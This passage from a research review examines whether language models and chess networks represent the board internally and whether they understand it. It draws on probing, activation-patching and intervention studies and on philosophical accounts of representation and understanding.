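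Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these results. Tang's paper dates from May 2026, but the general models in it are much older, and the ChessArena models are from 2025. Nobody seems to have published a board-stating score for a model released in the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. In 2025, o3 made legal moves 87 percent of the time without a board, so current thinking models may fail less often than DeepSeek-R1 did.

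### Wrong answers from models with better information

A model's activations can contain more accurate information than its answers. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared the two in three games, none of them chess. In the first, the model repeatedly plays an opponent with a fixed but unknown strategy. The second is simplified poker with 20 cards and three players. In the third, The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word, and those who know it try to identify the one who doesn't.

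The researchers studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained linear probes to predict hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from middle-layer activations at the last token before the model chose its action. They also gave the model the same context and asked it to state the same facts. In four of the five comparisons, the probe was more accurate than the stated answer, and the stated answer was sometimes barely better than always guessing the most common value.

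The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon. The researchers couldn't train an ordinary linear probe for it, so they measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representations of the possible words. This cruder method did worse than asking the model.

Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether the probe itself was doing the inference. They trained the same kind of linear classifier on the raw information in the prompt, as Garg did with the record of disc placements in Othello. This classifier was nearly as accurate as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, which one can estimate by counting past actions. It stayed near chance for the opponent's type and for the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), so the network must have done some of the inference for those two.

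The comparison still favours the probe somewhat, because the probe was trained on many examples with correct answers and the model had no such training. A model given a few solved examples in its prompt might do better. The hidden facts were also uncertain in most cases, whereas a list of chess moves determines the board exactly. Even so, the study makes it risky to conclude that a model has no internal board just because it can't write one out. The six models that scored 0.0 percent in the test by Hwang and colleagues could contain a partly correct board that doesn't appear in their answers.

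### Correct boards that the move may not depend on

The same study found a gap between the information that probes decoded from the model and the model's actions. The researchers estimated that a player who acted optimally on that information would have earned more than the model in about 95 percent of games. When they changed the activations to represent a different belief, the model's choices changed only slightly. Writing beliefs into the prompt had a stronger effect, but neither method consistently increased the model's earnings.

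In chess, a model could therefore state every piece correctly and still choose its move without using that board. It might, for example, copy a common reply from memory and write out the board only because the prompt required it. A correct board in the model's written reasoning doesn't show that the model used it either. Tang cites Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), who found that models were at least as accurate with incorrect or incoherent reasoning text as with correct reasoning.

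In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves after a series of "latent thoughts", activations that the model feeds back into itself instead of turning them into words. The final version made legal moves 61 percent of the time. That share did not measurably change when he replaced the latent thoughts with one fixed list of numbers or with random noise of the same size. Removing them lowered it slightly, while setting them to exactly zero lowered it to 9 percent.

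The model's moves evidently did not depend on the contents of its latent thoughts. But the prompt always included the position in FEN, so the model had little need to store a board in those thoughts. Kshirsagar's result might be different for a model that received only moves and had to reconstruct the position from them.

Researchers could run a similar test on a written board. After a model writes out the position in its reasoning, they would remove one piece from that text and let the model continue. If the model relied on the written board, its move should fit the altered position rather than the one implied by the original list of moves. If it ignored the change, it would be using the move list, an internal board or a memorised reply.

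### A comparison that nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to have probed a general-purpose model for the chess board and compared the result with both the board the model states and the moves it chooses. The probes in the previous sections were run on models trained only on chess, which can't answer questions. The tests of general models in this section use only their answers and moves. Sobotka and colleagues measured all three, but in other games.

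Researchers could run the experiment on any model whose weights are public. They would give it a list of moves from an unfamiliar game, probe its activations after the last move, then ask in separate runs for the full board and for a legal move. If the probe succeeded but the written board was wrong, the model would be failing to report the position. If the probe and the written board were both correct but the move was illegal, the model would either not be using the board or be misapplying the rules. Editing the activations could help distinguish these two cases.

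The probe would have to read the activations before the model wrote any reasoning. Once the model has written out the position in FEN, the contents of every square are explicit in the text, so a high probe score might mean only that the network can read the position from what it has already written.

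## From where the pieces stand to what the position means

A model could state every board correctly and never make an illegal move, yet still play chess badly. Consider this position, with White to move:

- White: king g1, queen e2, rook e1, bishop b3, pawns f2, g2 and h2
- Black: king g8, queen c7, rook d8, pawns a4, f7, g7 and h7

A perfect board probe would produce this list and 50 empty squares. A chess player would notice at least four more things:

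- A pin: the bishop on b3 attacks the pawn on f7, and Black's king stands behind it on the same diagonal, so the pawn can't move.
- A threat: Black's pawn on a4 attacks the bishop and can take it next move.
- A forced mate: White's queen goes to e8 with check. Black's only legal reply is to take it with the rook. White's rook then recaptures with checkmate, because Black's own pawns shut the king in.
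- A plan: if the game continues, Black can try to promote the a-pawn, since White has no pawns on that side of the board to stop it.

All of this follows from the list and the rules, just as the board follows from the moves of a game, but someone still has to work it out. The pin depends on how three pieces line up, the threat on what the opponent could do next, and the mate on a sequence of three single moves. The plan also requires a judgement about which side benefits from a longer game. Showing that a model understands chess therefore takes a different test from showing that it knows the board. Most of the networks in this section receive the board as input, so the only question is what they compute from it.

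### Probing for pins, forks and captures

Karvonen and colleagues trained linear probes for 15 properties of positions on the 8-layer Chess-GPT, which has to reconstruct the board. Six properties had F1 scores below 0.95. The other nine include the board itself and some that are little more than piece counts, such as whether the player to move still has a queen or both bishops. The table shows the six low scores and, for comparison, the score for squares that the opponent attacks.

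| Property | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| The player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| The player has a fork (one piece attacks several valuable ones) | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Two pieces of the same type can reach the same square | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Squares the player can legally move to | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Squares the opponent attacks | 0.96 | 0.82 |

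Training clearly made pins and forks easier for the probe to detect, but a score of 0.67 is far below the 0.98 for the board. If misses and false alarms are equally common, the probe misses a third of the pins. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent these properties linearly, and say that further experiments are needed to establish whether it represents them at all.

The probe could score poorly on whether the player can capture the queen even if Chess-GPT has all the necessary information in linear form and combines it only when choosing a move. Suppose one direction in the activations encodes "my knight attacks d5" and another encodes "the enemy queen is on d5". The player can capture the queen only if both are true. The probe computes a weighted sum, which can add up such clues across the board but can't determine whether two of them concern the same square.

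The model's legal play also suggests that the pin score understates what the model can do. It makes legal moves 99.6 percent of the time, so it very rarely moves a pinned piece illegally. Either such moves seldom look good in the positions that arise in human games, or the model takes pins into account in a form that the probe can't detect.

It would help to know how well the same probe does when it is given the true board. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The input to its network is the current position and several earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes on this input, on each of the network's 20 blocks of layers, and on versions of the network saved during training. Probes on the input and on the untrained network did poorly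 for many concepts. In versions saved after about 32,000 of the million training steps, accuracy rose quickly from block to block and usually levelled off after the tenth.

The concepts included whether a pawn is pinned to the king and whether the opponent threatens mate in one move. A weighted sum of the input predicted these concepts less accurately, so the network must have computed something relevant to them. McGrath and colleagues point out that their method shows only correlation.

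One probe used AlphaZero's activations to predict the score that an older version of Stockfish gives a position without looking ahead. In 12 positions, its prediction favoured White far more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The activations may already have reflected the capture, which a score based on the pieces currently on the board would leave out.

### Whether a readable concept matters for play

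The probe for "both bishops are still on the board" scored a perfect 1.00 on Chess-GPT. Strong players value having both bishops because together they cover the light and dark squares. But the probe would score just as well on a network that recorded both bishops without treating them as an advantage.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) measured how much such concepts matter by removing them from the training of the small network that Stockfish 15.1, a strong chess program, uses to evaluate positions. For each concept, they trained a new copy without any position in which the concept was present. One copy, for example, was trained without positions in which only one player had both bishops. Each copy then played 9,000 games against a copy trained on all the data, and the researchers used its loss in Elo rating to measure the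 concept's importance.

| Concept missing from training | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on squares of opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

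A loss of 21.7 points means scoring about 47 percent against the regular version instead of 50. The researchers invented the last concept as a control that should be irrelevant to play, and its effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The researchers also probed the regular network for each concept. Probe accuracy was nearly identical for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although the copy trained without the bishop pair lost twice as many points as the copy trained without the knight pair. Across the six concepts, the correlation between accuracy and importance was 0.69 for linear probes and 0.73 for small neural networks. It rose to 0.83 and 0.92 when they instead used the drop in probe accuracy between the regular network and the copy trained without the concept. Subtracting the score of an untrained network did not raise the correlation.

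Six concepts are too few to say how strong the relationship is. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.69 from six points could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.96. The comparison between bishops and knights is more convincing because one counterexample is enough, and the difference in Elo is well outside the margins of error.

The measure of importance also has a weakness, which Pálsson and Björnsson partly acknowledge. Removing positions from training can also remove other useful information. The copy trained without bishop-pair advantages valued the second bishop too little, as one would expect, but the copy trained without knight-pair advantages valued the second knight too much. The knight copy therefore lost points because it evaluated unfamiliar positions wrongly, so its losses don't directly measure how much the regular network relies on the concept.

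### Human concepts in deeper layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that human concepts become harder to read in the later layers of a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. The model has 270 million weights and 18 layers, and it reads the position in FEN. If it computed its moves from human concepts, one might expect those concepts to remain readable in the later layers.

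Lomasov and colleagues probed for six strategic themes, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). They trained the probes on positions from a standard test suite of 1,500, which experts had labelled by theme. The best probes reached 80 to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but by layer 15 accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 percent. They conclude that the layers responsible for strong play diverge from human ways of thinking.

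A less dramatic explanation is that early layers are close to the input, so a probe there may be able to detect a theme from typical piece placements. Later layers may have discarded information the network no longer needs, as may also have happened in the models that Balogh and Jelasity probed. Comparing these results with results from probes on the input itself, as in the AlphaZero study, would help separate the two explanations.

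In AlphaZero, however, accuracy for many concepts levelled off in the later layers instead of falling, although Stockfish's count of material became harder to read there late in training. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) probed two networks that play the board game Go. Simple patterns that a program can detect on the board were easiest to read in early layers, while terms from human reviewers' comments on the games were easiest to read in later ones. The layer where human concepts appear therefore depends on the network and on how researchers define the concepts.

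Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, which makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each of six themes. With the best method, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent. The researchers describe the overall drop as 10 to 20 percent, but their results show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points across the six themes and three kinds of probe. Because they trained these probes on standard chess, part of the loss could come from the probes rather than the network.

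### Weak play from a network with better information

A network's activations can contain information that its moves don't show. The clearest case is Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human moves at a chosen skill level. It receives the board and both players' ratings, grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. When the rating is low, its training rewards it for predicting weak players' mistakes.

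In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. They changed the rating while keeping the board and the weights fixed, and used linear probes to detect 172 concepts, such as forks, pins and pieces with more attackers than defenders. Average accuracy was about 96 percent and hardly varied with the rating. Even probes trained at the highest rating and applied at the lowest were about 93 percent accurate.

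The network's blunders at low ratings therefore don't come from losing these concepts. This is partly to be expected, because the network receives the full board at every rating, and 128 of the 172 concepts concern attackers and defenders on single squares.

Jiao and colleagues tested whether better moves were also available by retraining only the last layer, which turns 1,024 activations into move scores. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. It still reached 80.0 percent when they trained the new layer only on activations from the highest rating. Because this layer can only reweight what the rest of the network computes, the low-rating activations must contain much of what is needed to find the best move.

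However, each retrained layer had an advantage over Maia-2 because it was trained only on positions where its concept was present and the best move dealt with it. A layer trained on threats to a piece on c4, for example, could learn to favour moves that save that piece. The result is closer to a successful probe for the best move than to evidence that the original network almost chose it. On positions for other concepts, the retrained layers mostly did worse than the original network.

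In a further experiment, Jiao and colleagues left the last layer unchanged. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with a concept and strengthened them in the activations. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest band from 14.4 to 42.7 percent, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3 percent. Average probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The network can therefore respond more strongly to the concept without retraining, which supports the view that the rating affects how the network uses the information.

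Chess-GPT isn't given the players' ratings, but it seems to infer them from the moves. Karvonen computed the model's average activations in 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, then subtracted the weak-player average from the strong-player average. He added the resulting "skill direction" to the activations while the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level, and subtracted it in another 5,000. Half of the tests began from the normal starting position and half after 20 random moves. The table gives the win rates.

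| Model and start | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After random moves, the larger model's win rate fell to 16.7 percent, and adding the skill direction brought it back to 43.2 percent. Karvonen attributes the drop to the model predicting more weak moves, because random moves look like the moves of weak players. In support of this, his probe for playing strength classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 games with random moves as low skill. The low win rate alone therefore doesn't show that the model can't play unfamiliar positions.

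This edit can't have given the model new knowledge of chess, since it adds the same list of numbers at every point in every game. It must have helped the network make better use of what it could already compute about each position. But the edited model still won much less often than from the normal start, so the inferred rating may explain only part of the weakness.

The same explanation works less well for illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity found that random openings also made a model trained on Lichess games break the rules more often. A model that imitates weak players should play worse moves, but not illegal ones, because their recorded games contain only legal moves.

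### Looking ahead

The concepts in these studies mostly describe the current board. The mate in the example depends on later moves, because giving up the queen on e8 makes sense only if White can recapture there. A network could find the queen move by calculating that sequence or by recognising a common pattern, a king shut in behind its own pawns.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of calculation in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but the paper studies the network alone. The network is a transformer that receives the board and keeps a separate list of activations for each square, so researchers can change what it computes about one square at a time.

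Their intervention, activation patching, replaces activations for one position with those for another, like the board swap described earlier, but only at a single square. The second position is a slightly altered version of the first with a different best move. The researchers then measure how much less the network favours the original best move. The replacement should have little effect at most squares, but in Leela, certain squares involved in later moves of the best sequence had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. Some of the network's attention heads also carried information between the squares of later and earlier moves.

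The researchers also trained a probe to predict the move a player will make after the opponent's reply. It was correct 92 percent of the time in positions where Leela finds a single best line of play. On its own, this would be weak evidence of calculation, because a follow-up is often easy to guess once the first move is clear, like the recapture in the example. The patching results are stronger evidence because they show that the choice of the first move depends on activations at squares that matter only later.

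The example would be a poor test of this because both of White's moves end on e8, so their effects would be hard to separate. Even in suitable positions, a network with a fixed number of layers can consider only a limited number of continuations, and it could depend on later squares without searching systematically. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) takes up the larger task of following the computation from the board to the chosen move.

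### What strong play can show

Winning games tests concepts and calculation together, and researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts matter. This is useful because a network may use concepts that no human list includes. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero's activations and tested whether four of the world's top grandmasters could learn them from example positions and apply them. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, report that their network recognises trapped pieces and fortresses (defensive set-ups that a stronger side can't break through). Leading conventional programs handle both poorly. So a low score on standard human concepts would not show that a strong network lacks understanding.

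But playing strength can depend heavily on familiar positions. Lomasov and colleagues note that the grandmaster-level transformer they studied has a rating of about 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to an amateur level in Chess960. The two games share the same rules for moving pieces and most of the same strategic principles. A person whose play dropped that far would seem to have relied more on known positions than on general principles.

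The three kinds of evidence would show different things about a model given the position at the start of this section. If the model plays the queen to e8, it has found the right move, possibly by recognising a pattern. A concept probe could show that the pin on f7 is readable from the model's activations, but not that the pin affects its choice. A test of look-ahead could show whether the model chooses the queen move because of the recapture that follows.

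Chess-GPT's play is moderately good evidence that it understands positions, since it can compete with Stockfish's weakest level in games it has not memorised. The evidence from concept probes is mixed, and Karvonen's experiments don't test look-ahead. Researchers could test for it using positions where a move works only because of a particular follow-up. They would train a probe to predict the follow-up before the model makes its first move, then weaken the direction the probe finds in the model's activations. If the model looks ahead, it should become less likely to play the first move, while equally good moves that don't need the follow-up should be almost unaffected.

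## What accounts of understanding say about board probes

A linear probe classifies 99.6 percent of squares correctly from the larger Chess-GPT's activations, and deleting a piece from those activations changes the model's moves roughly as expected. Several philosophers have asked what else understanding would require. They mostly discuss Othello-GPT or language models in general, but their answers can be applied to chess.

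### Connections, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from a common idea in the philosophy of knowledge, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- Conceptual understanding: the model connects different appearances of the same thing through a single internal feature.
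- State-of-the-world understanding: the model connects features into facts and, in the more demanding cases, updates those facts as the situation changes.
- Principled understanding: the model has found a rule from which many separate facts follow.

Their main example of a concept is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and most strongly only when the input concerned the bridge. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge, so the feature also affected the output.

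The same test applies to a chess feature such as "white knight on f3". It should be active whichever route the knight took to f3, and inactive when the knight is elsewhere. Karvonen's F1 scores combine these two requirements, and all of them were at least 0.97 for the trained networks. Together with the deletion edits, these scores make a fairly good case for conceptual understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's sense.

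They consider Othello-GPT a clear case of a model that tracks a changing world state, and Chess-GPT passes similar tests. They think chess pieces are easier to track than Othello discs, because the move list directly gives a knight's location. That understates the difficulty of PGN, which usually omits the square a piece came from.

Beckmann and Queloz also look for evidence that a model treats the facts about a board as a system. In the Othello model trained on championship games, the most probable move depended partly on distant squares that had no effect on whether that move was legal. A score from 64 separate probes, one per square, can't show whether a chess model relates the squares to each other in this way.

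Their best example of principled understanding is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. Much later in training, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100 percent. The network had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle and to combine them using identities such as

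cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

where a and b are the numbers to add and w is a multiple of 2π/113. Going once around the circle leads back to the starting point, so the same calculation works for every pair of numbers.

A chess equivalent would be a compact mechanism for how bishops move that the network applies on every diagonal. Karvonen's probes can't detect one, because their labels name pieces rather than rules. Even if Chess-GPT has such a mechanism, it might not determine every move. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a mixture of good and bad mechanisms running in parallel. In one study they cite, a model had a mechanism that processed the logical form of arguments correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the premises often overrode it.

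### The climate model and its jet streams

Beckmann and Queloz discuss an objection based on climate models. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, the bands of fast wind high in the atmosphere, but they still appear in the simulation, and a suitable classifier could find them. We wouldn't say that the climate model understands jet streams, so the sceptic asks why a language model should count as understanding the board just because a probe can decode it.

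They give three replies based on Othello-GPT. First, a linear probe can read the board, so the network has organised the information in a simple way. Second, the probe's directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and a two-dimensional plot of all the directions roughly reproduces the board's grid. Third, editing the model's internal representation of the board changes its moves.

The plot of the grid is the weakest evidence, as they partly acknowledge. Li and colleagues had found a fainter grid even with probes trained on random projections of the moves, and nobody has shown how the network uses the arrangement. An ordinary chess program can store neighbouring squares anywhere in memory and still play correctly, so understanding doesn't require a grid-like layout.

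The other two replies show that the model represents the board explicitly and that this representation affects the output, but a climate model might pass similar tests. A classifier could probably find a jet stream by looking for high values among the stored wind speeds. If someone changed the winds that form it, the simulated weather would change too.

A better reason to treat the two cases differently is that Othello-GPT's training favoured a board representation because it helps the network predict moves, whereas people wrote the climate model's equations and interpret its results. Someone who finds this difference unimportant could also accept that the climate model understands jet streams in a limited sense. The two sides would then agree on how both systems work and disagree only about what the word "understand" should cover.

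### Four conditions for systematic understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a deliberately undemanding definition that applies to both people and machines. A system understands a property of something, such as which moves are legal in a game, if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains an adequate model of the thing.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
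3. Stable conventions connect the model to the thing, such as the rule that "Nf3" stands for a knight move to f3.
4. The system can use the model to derive approximately correct claims about the property.

Freeborn defines memorisation in terms of compression. A hypothesis H compresses a set of data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L is the length of the best description in bits, and L(D | H) is what remains to be described once H is known. A table of all the training games gives no compression because it grows with every game. Chess-GPT can't be such a table. At 32 bits per weight, the larger version takes up 1.6 billion bits, while its training text takes up 32.5 billion at five bits per character. This doesn't rule out memorised fragments.

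Freeborn also suggests a robustness test, in which the system's prediction should stay about the same when something irrelevant to the property changes. In chess, one could change the order of the moves that lead to a position. The compression test that Vafa and colleagues used for taxi routes is similar. A probe score from ordinary games doesn't measure this robustness.

Freeborn concludes from the probes and edits that Othello-GPT understands both the game and the state of the board. The claim about the board is hard to reconcile with his fourth condition, which requires the system itself to produce claims about the property it is said to understand. Othello-GPT outputs only moves, and Freeborn says that a probe trained afterwards is the investigator's tool, not part of the system's competence. On a strict reading, Othello-GPT can understand which moves are legal, using an internal board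 to work them out, but not what stands on a particular square.

The same applies to Chess-GPT. If someone permanently attached Karvonen's probes and released the combination as a single system, its statements about the board could satisfy the fourth condition, although nothing inside the original network would have changed. The 99.6 percent accuracy would then measure the system's own ability. Whether the system understands the board depends partly on what one counts as part of it.

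Under this definition, understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn expects neural networks to acquire it mostly as a patchwork of locally reliable rules, which he calls fractured understanding. The illegal moves that Lichess-trained models make after random openings fit this description. He thinks much human understanding is similar, and points out that chess grandmasters rely on recognising patterns rather than explicit search.

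### When the internal board is wrong

An older tradition holds that to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that probes are directly relevant on this view, and gives Othello-GPT as an example. If carrying information is enough for representation, nothing in particular prevents a language model from representing the world.

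This is the view most favourable to a high probe score, but in chess it is too generous. Let T be the text of a game, A the activations computed from it and B the board. Then

I(B; A) ≤ I(B; T) = H(B)

where I(B; A) is the information that the activations carry about the board, and H(B) is the total uncertainty about the board before one has seen the game. The equality holds because the moves determine the board, and the inequality because the network computes its activations from the text alone. On this view, an untrained network that preserves the moves therefore represents the board as well as a trained one does.

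Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give a comparison that shows why information isn't enough. If someone throws block letters into a pond, the right equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. They turn to three criteria that the philosopher Harding (2023) proposed for calling a pattern of activations a representation:

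- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern can represent the property wrongly.

Standard probing tests only whether the network carries information about the board, while the deletion edits are evidence that the model uses it. The opening 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6 can also show what misrepresentation would look like. Suppose the network fails to register Black's last move, so the probe still finds White's bishop on c6 and Black's pawn on d7, and the model continues with 5.Bxb7. This move is a legal capture on the internal board, but it is illegal in the actual game because Black has just captured that bishop and White's other bishop moves only on dark squares.

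A mistake like this would be better evidence than another correct square, because when the internal board is wrong, it allows different moves from the real one, and we can see which board the model follows. A single case could be a coincidence, or the probe could be misreading the activations. Researchers could check by correcting the two squares in the activations and seeing whether the model stops playing the illegal move. In most of the models Balogh and Jelasity tested, only a minority of the illegal moves they examined were legal on the decoded board, so wrong boards of this kind may explain few of those models' errors.

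*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the possibility of error as a separate criterion for representation. The reason for including it is that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, but the paper argues that neither explains anything by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes criteria for when a language model has beliefs, also finds the criterion redundant for its purposes.

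In chess, the criterion raises a useful question about what an internal state represents. Chess-GPT's features for check nearly always stopped activating when Kutasov and Steinberg removed the plus sign that marks check. Either the features wrongly represented the position as having no check, or they correctly represented the text as having no plus sign. Beckmann and Queloz cite the view that training gives internal states their functions by selecting them for their effects, and that these functions determine what counts as an error. But checks and plus signs almost always occurred together in the training games, so we can't tell from selection which of the two the features are for. This is less of a problem for pieces on squares, because no single mark in the notation always matches the contents of a square.

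### What interventions can establish

Millière and Buckner treat one thing as a cause of another if changing the first, while holding everything else fixed, would change the second. They add that the model's behaviour has to change in a way that fits what the model supposedly represents, since almost any disturbance has some effect.

Their best illustration comes from Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), who edited the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, to indicate that a word was either inside or outside a relative clause. If the model uses this information to match verbs to their subjects, the wrong edit should cause more errors and the right edit should cause fewer. Random damage is unlikely to improve the model's grammar, so editing in both directions is a stricter test than deletion alone. In chess, researchers could edit the activations both to add a piece that blocks a bishop's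 path and to remove one that already blocks it.

Millière and Buckner think this research should ideally produce explanations in terms of successive computational steps. Editing Chess-GPT's internal representation of the board doesn't provide such an explanation, because it can show that the representation affects the model's moves but not that the network applies the rules of chess to it.

Accounts of understanding also warn against reading too much into good performance on tests designed for people. A person who plays thousands of new games without an illegal move must be keeping track of the board, because people have no other practical way to do it, but a network trained on 16 million games might have another way. Probes and edits are useful mainly because they provide evidence that the record of legal moves doesn't.

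### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language (its words and symbols) can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and they argue that text alone doesn't supply that relation. A sceptic could say the same about Chess-GPT, which was trained on text containing millions of instances of "Nf3" but had no access to the knight that the notation refers to.

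The best reply is that chess is defined by its rules. A knight is whatever moves as the rules say a knight moves, and people can play without a physical board. The position after a list of moves is therefore a large part of what the list means, and Chess-GPT has learned to reconstruct that position from form alone. This seriously challenges the claim that learning meaning from form alone is impossible in principle.

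High probe accuracy counts less against what Bender and Koller say about ordinary language. Legal chess moves depend strictly on the position, so the text contains very good evidence about it, whereas sentences about the weather depend much more loosely on the weather. Freeborn separates whether a model understands a language from whether this gives it an understanding of the world, and chess notation is so simple that the two questions are nearly the same.

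The factual part of this dispute is what a network can recover from text, and the board experiments provide direct evidence about that. Both sides can also agree that Chess-GPT is connected to physical chess sets and players' intentions only through game records. Whether it can understand "Nf3" with only that connection depends mostly on what "understand" means.

### Illegal moves and blindfold players

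In 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, argued that chatbots lack a world model because they make illegal chess moves. He reasoned that chatbots are trained on the rules and a great many games, so they shouldn't break the rules if they had built a proper model of chess. He was writing about general-purpose models, but one could make the same argument about the small chess models.

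Errors alone don't show that a model lacks understanding, because the same standard would rule out most people. A blindfold player hears the moves without seeing a board, much as these models receive only text. Such a player can forget that a piece has moved and announce an illegal move, and nobody concludes that he doesn't understand chess. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that errors don't always show a lack of competence, because limits on memory or attention can also cause them. But they also say that such explanations need independent evidence, because otherwise they could excuse any failure.

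We can get this evidence about a blindfold player by giving him a board. If he then plays legally, his problem was memory. Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison. When o3 was given the position, its share of illegal moves fell from about 13 percent to 2 percent, as we would expect if it mainly had trouble reconstructing the board. DeepSeek-R1 also improved, but more than one in six of its moves were still illegal. A person who made that many illegal moves while looking at the board would seem not to know the rules properly. However, the format of the position and the limit on answer length may have caused some of the model's failures.

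The pattern of errors also matters. Occasional slips in long games suggest a limited ability to keep track of the board, while repeated failures in one kind of position suggest a missing rule or a shortcut. Freeborn describes a simple example of systematic failure that Marcus used in 2018. A small network learned to repeat the number it received, using even numbers as training examples. It succeeded on other nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones.

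Some chess errors are systematic in this way. Chess-GPT made illegal moves in 40 percent of positions where White was in check but the text lacked the plus sign. A blindfold player who missed that many unannounced checks would seem to be listening for the word "check" rather than following the position. Still, these errors are evidence against only one part of the player's understanding, since someone who has never heard of en passant will also make systematic errors but can understand the rest of chess well.

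The model may make other errors because it doesn't reliably use knowledge it has. In the taxi model, strengthening the signal for the true intersection made illegal moves much less likely. That is the sort of independent evidence Millière and Buckner ask for. A similar result for illegal chess moves would be a good reply to Marcus.

Marcus could accept all of this and answer that a model of the board that fails in unusual positions isn't a world model, because a world model is supposed to handle new situations. Facts about how often the models fail, and why, can't fully settle whether he is right, because how reliable a representation must be to count as a world model is partly a choice about how to use the term.

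### A file that stores the position

Representing the board is not enough to understand it, since a text file with the position in FEN also represents the board. A program can read all 64 squares from the file without error, which is more accurate than probes of Chess-GPT. But the file can't update the position after a move, and it has no rule that applies to any other position.

An ordinary program that reads the file, updates it after each move and lists the legal moves is a much harder case. It uses the stored board, and it will produce illegal moves if someone corrupts a square. It applies the same rule to every bishop, and the order of past moves affects its output only where it matters under the rules. By Freeborn's four conditions, this short program understands which moves are legal better than any of the networks in this report. It also comes close to what Beckmann and Queloz call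 principled understanding, although they apply the term to rules that a model has discovered for itself.

Many people would still hesitate to say that the program understands chess. They might require a system to have learned the rules itself, which Chess-GPT has done to a considerable extent. They might also require it to use what it knows for other purposes, such as explaining a move or learning a variant, but Chess-GPT can only continue a game. If they require conscious experience, neither a board probe nor an edit to the board can show whether a system has it.

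### What "genuine" adds

People who ask whether a model "genuinely" understands the board usually want more than the probe result, but they differ on what. The table lists what each view requires beyond a board that a probe can read, and what a rise from 99.6 to 100 percent on the same probe would contribute.

| View | What "genuine" adds | What a perfect score would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Representation as information | Nothing | Almost nothing, since the text already determines the board |
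| Harding's criteria | The model uses the board and can get it wrong | Nothing about use, and no wrong boards to learn from |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Connections between facts, and at best a general rule | Slightly better evidence for features of single pieces |
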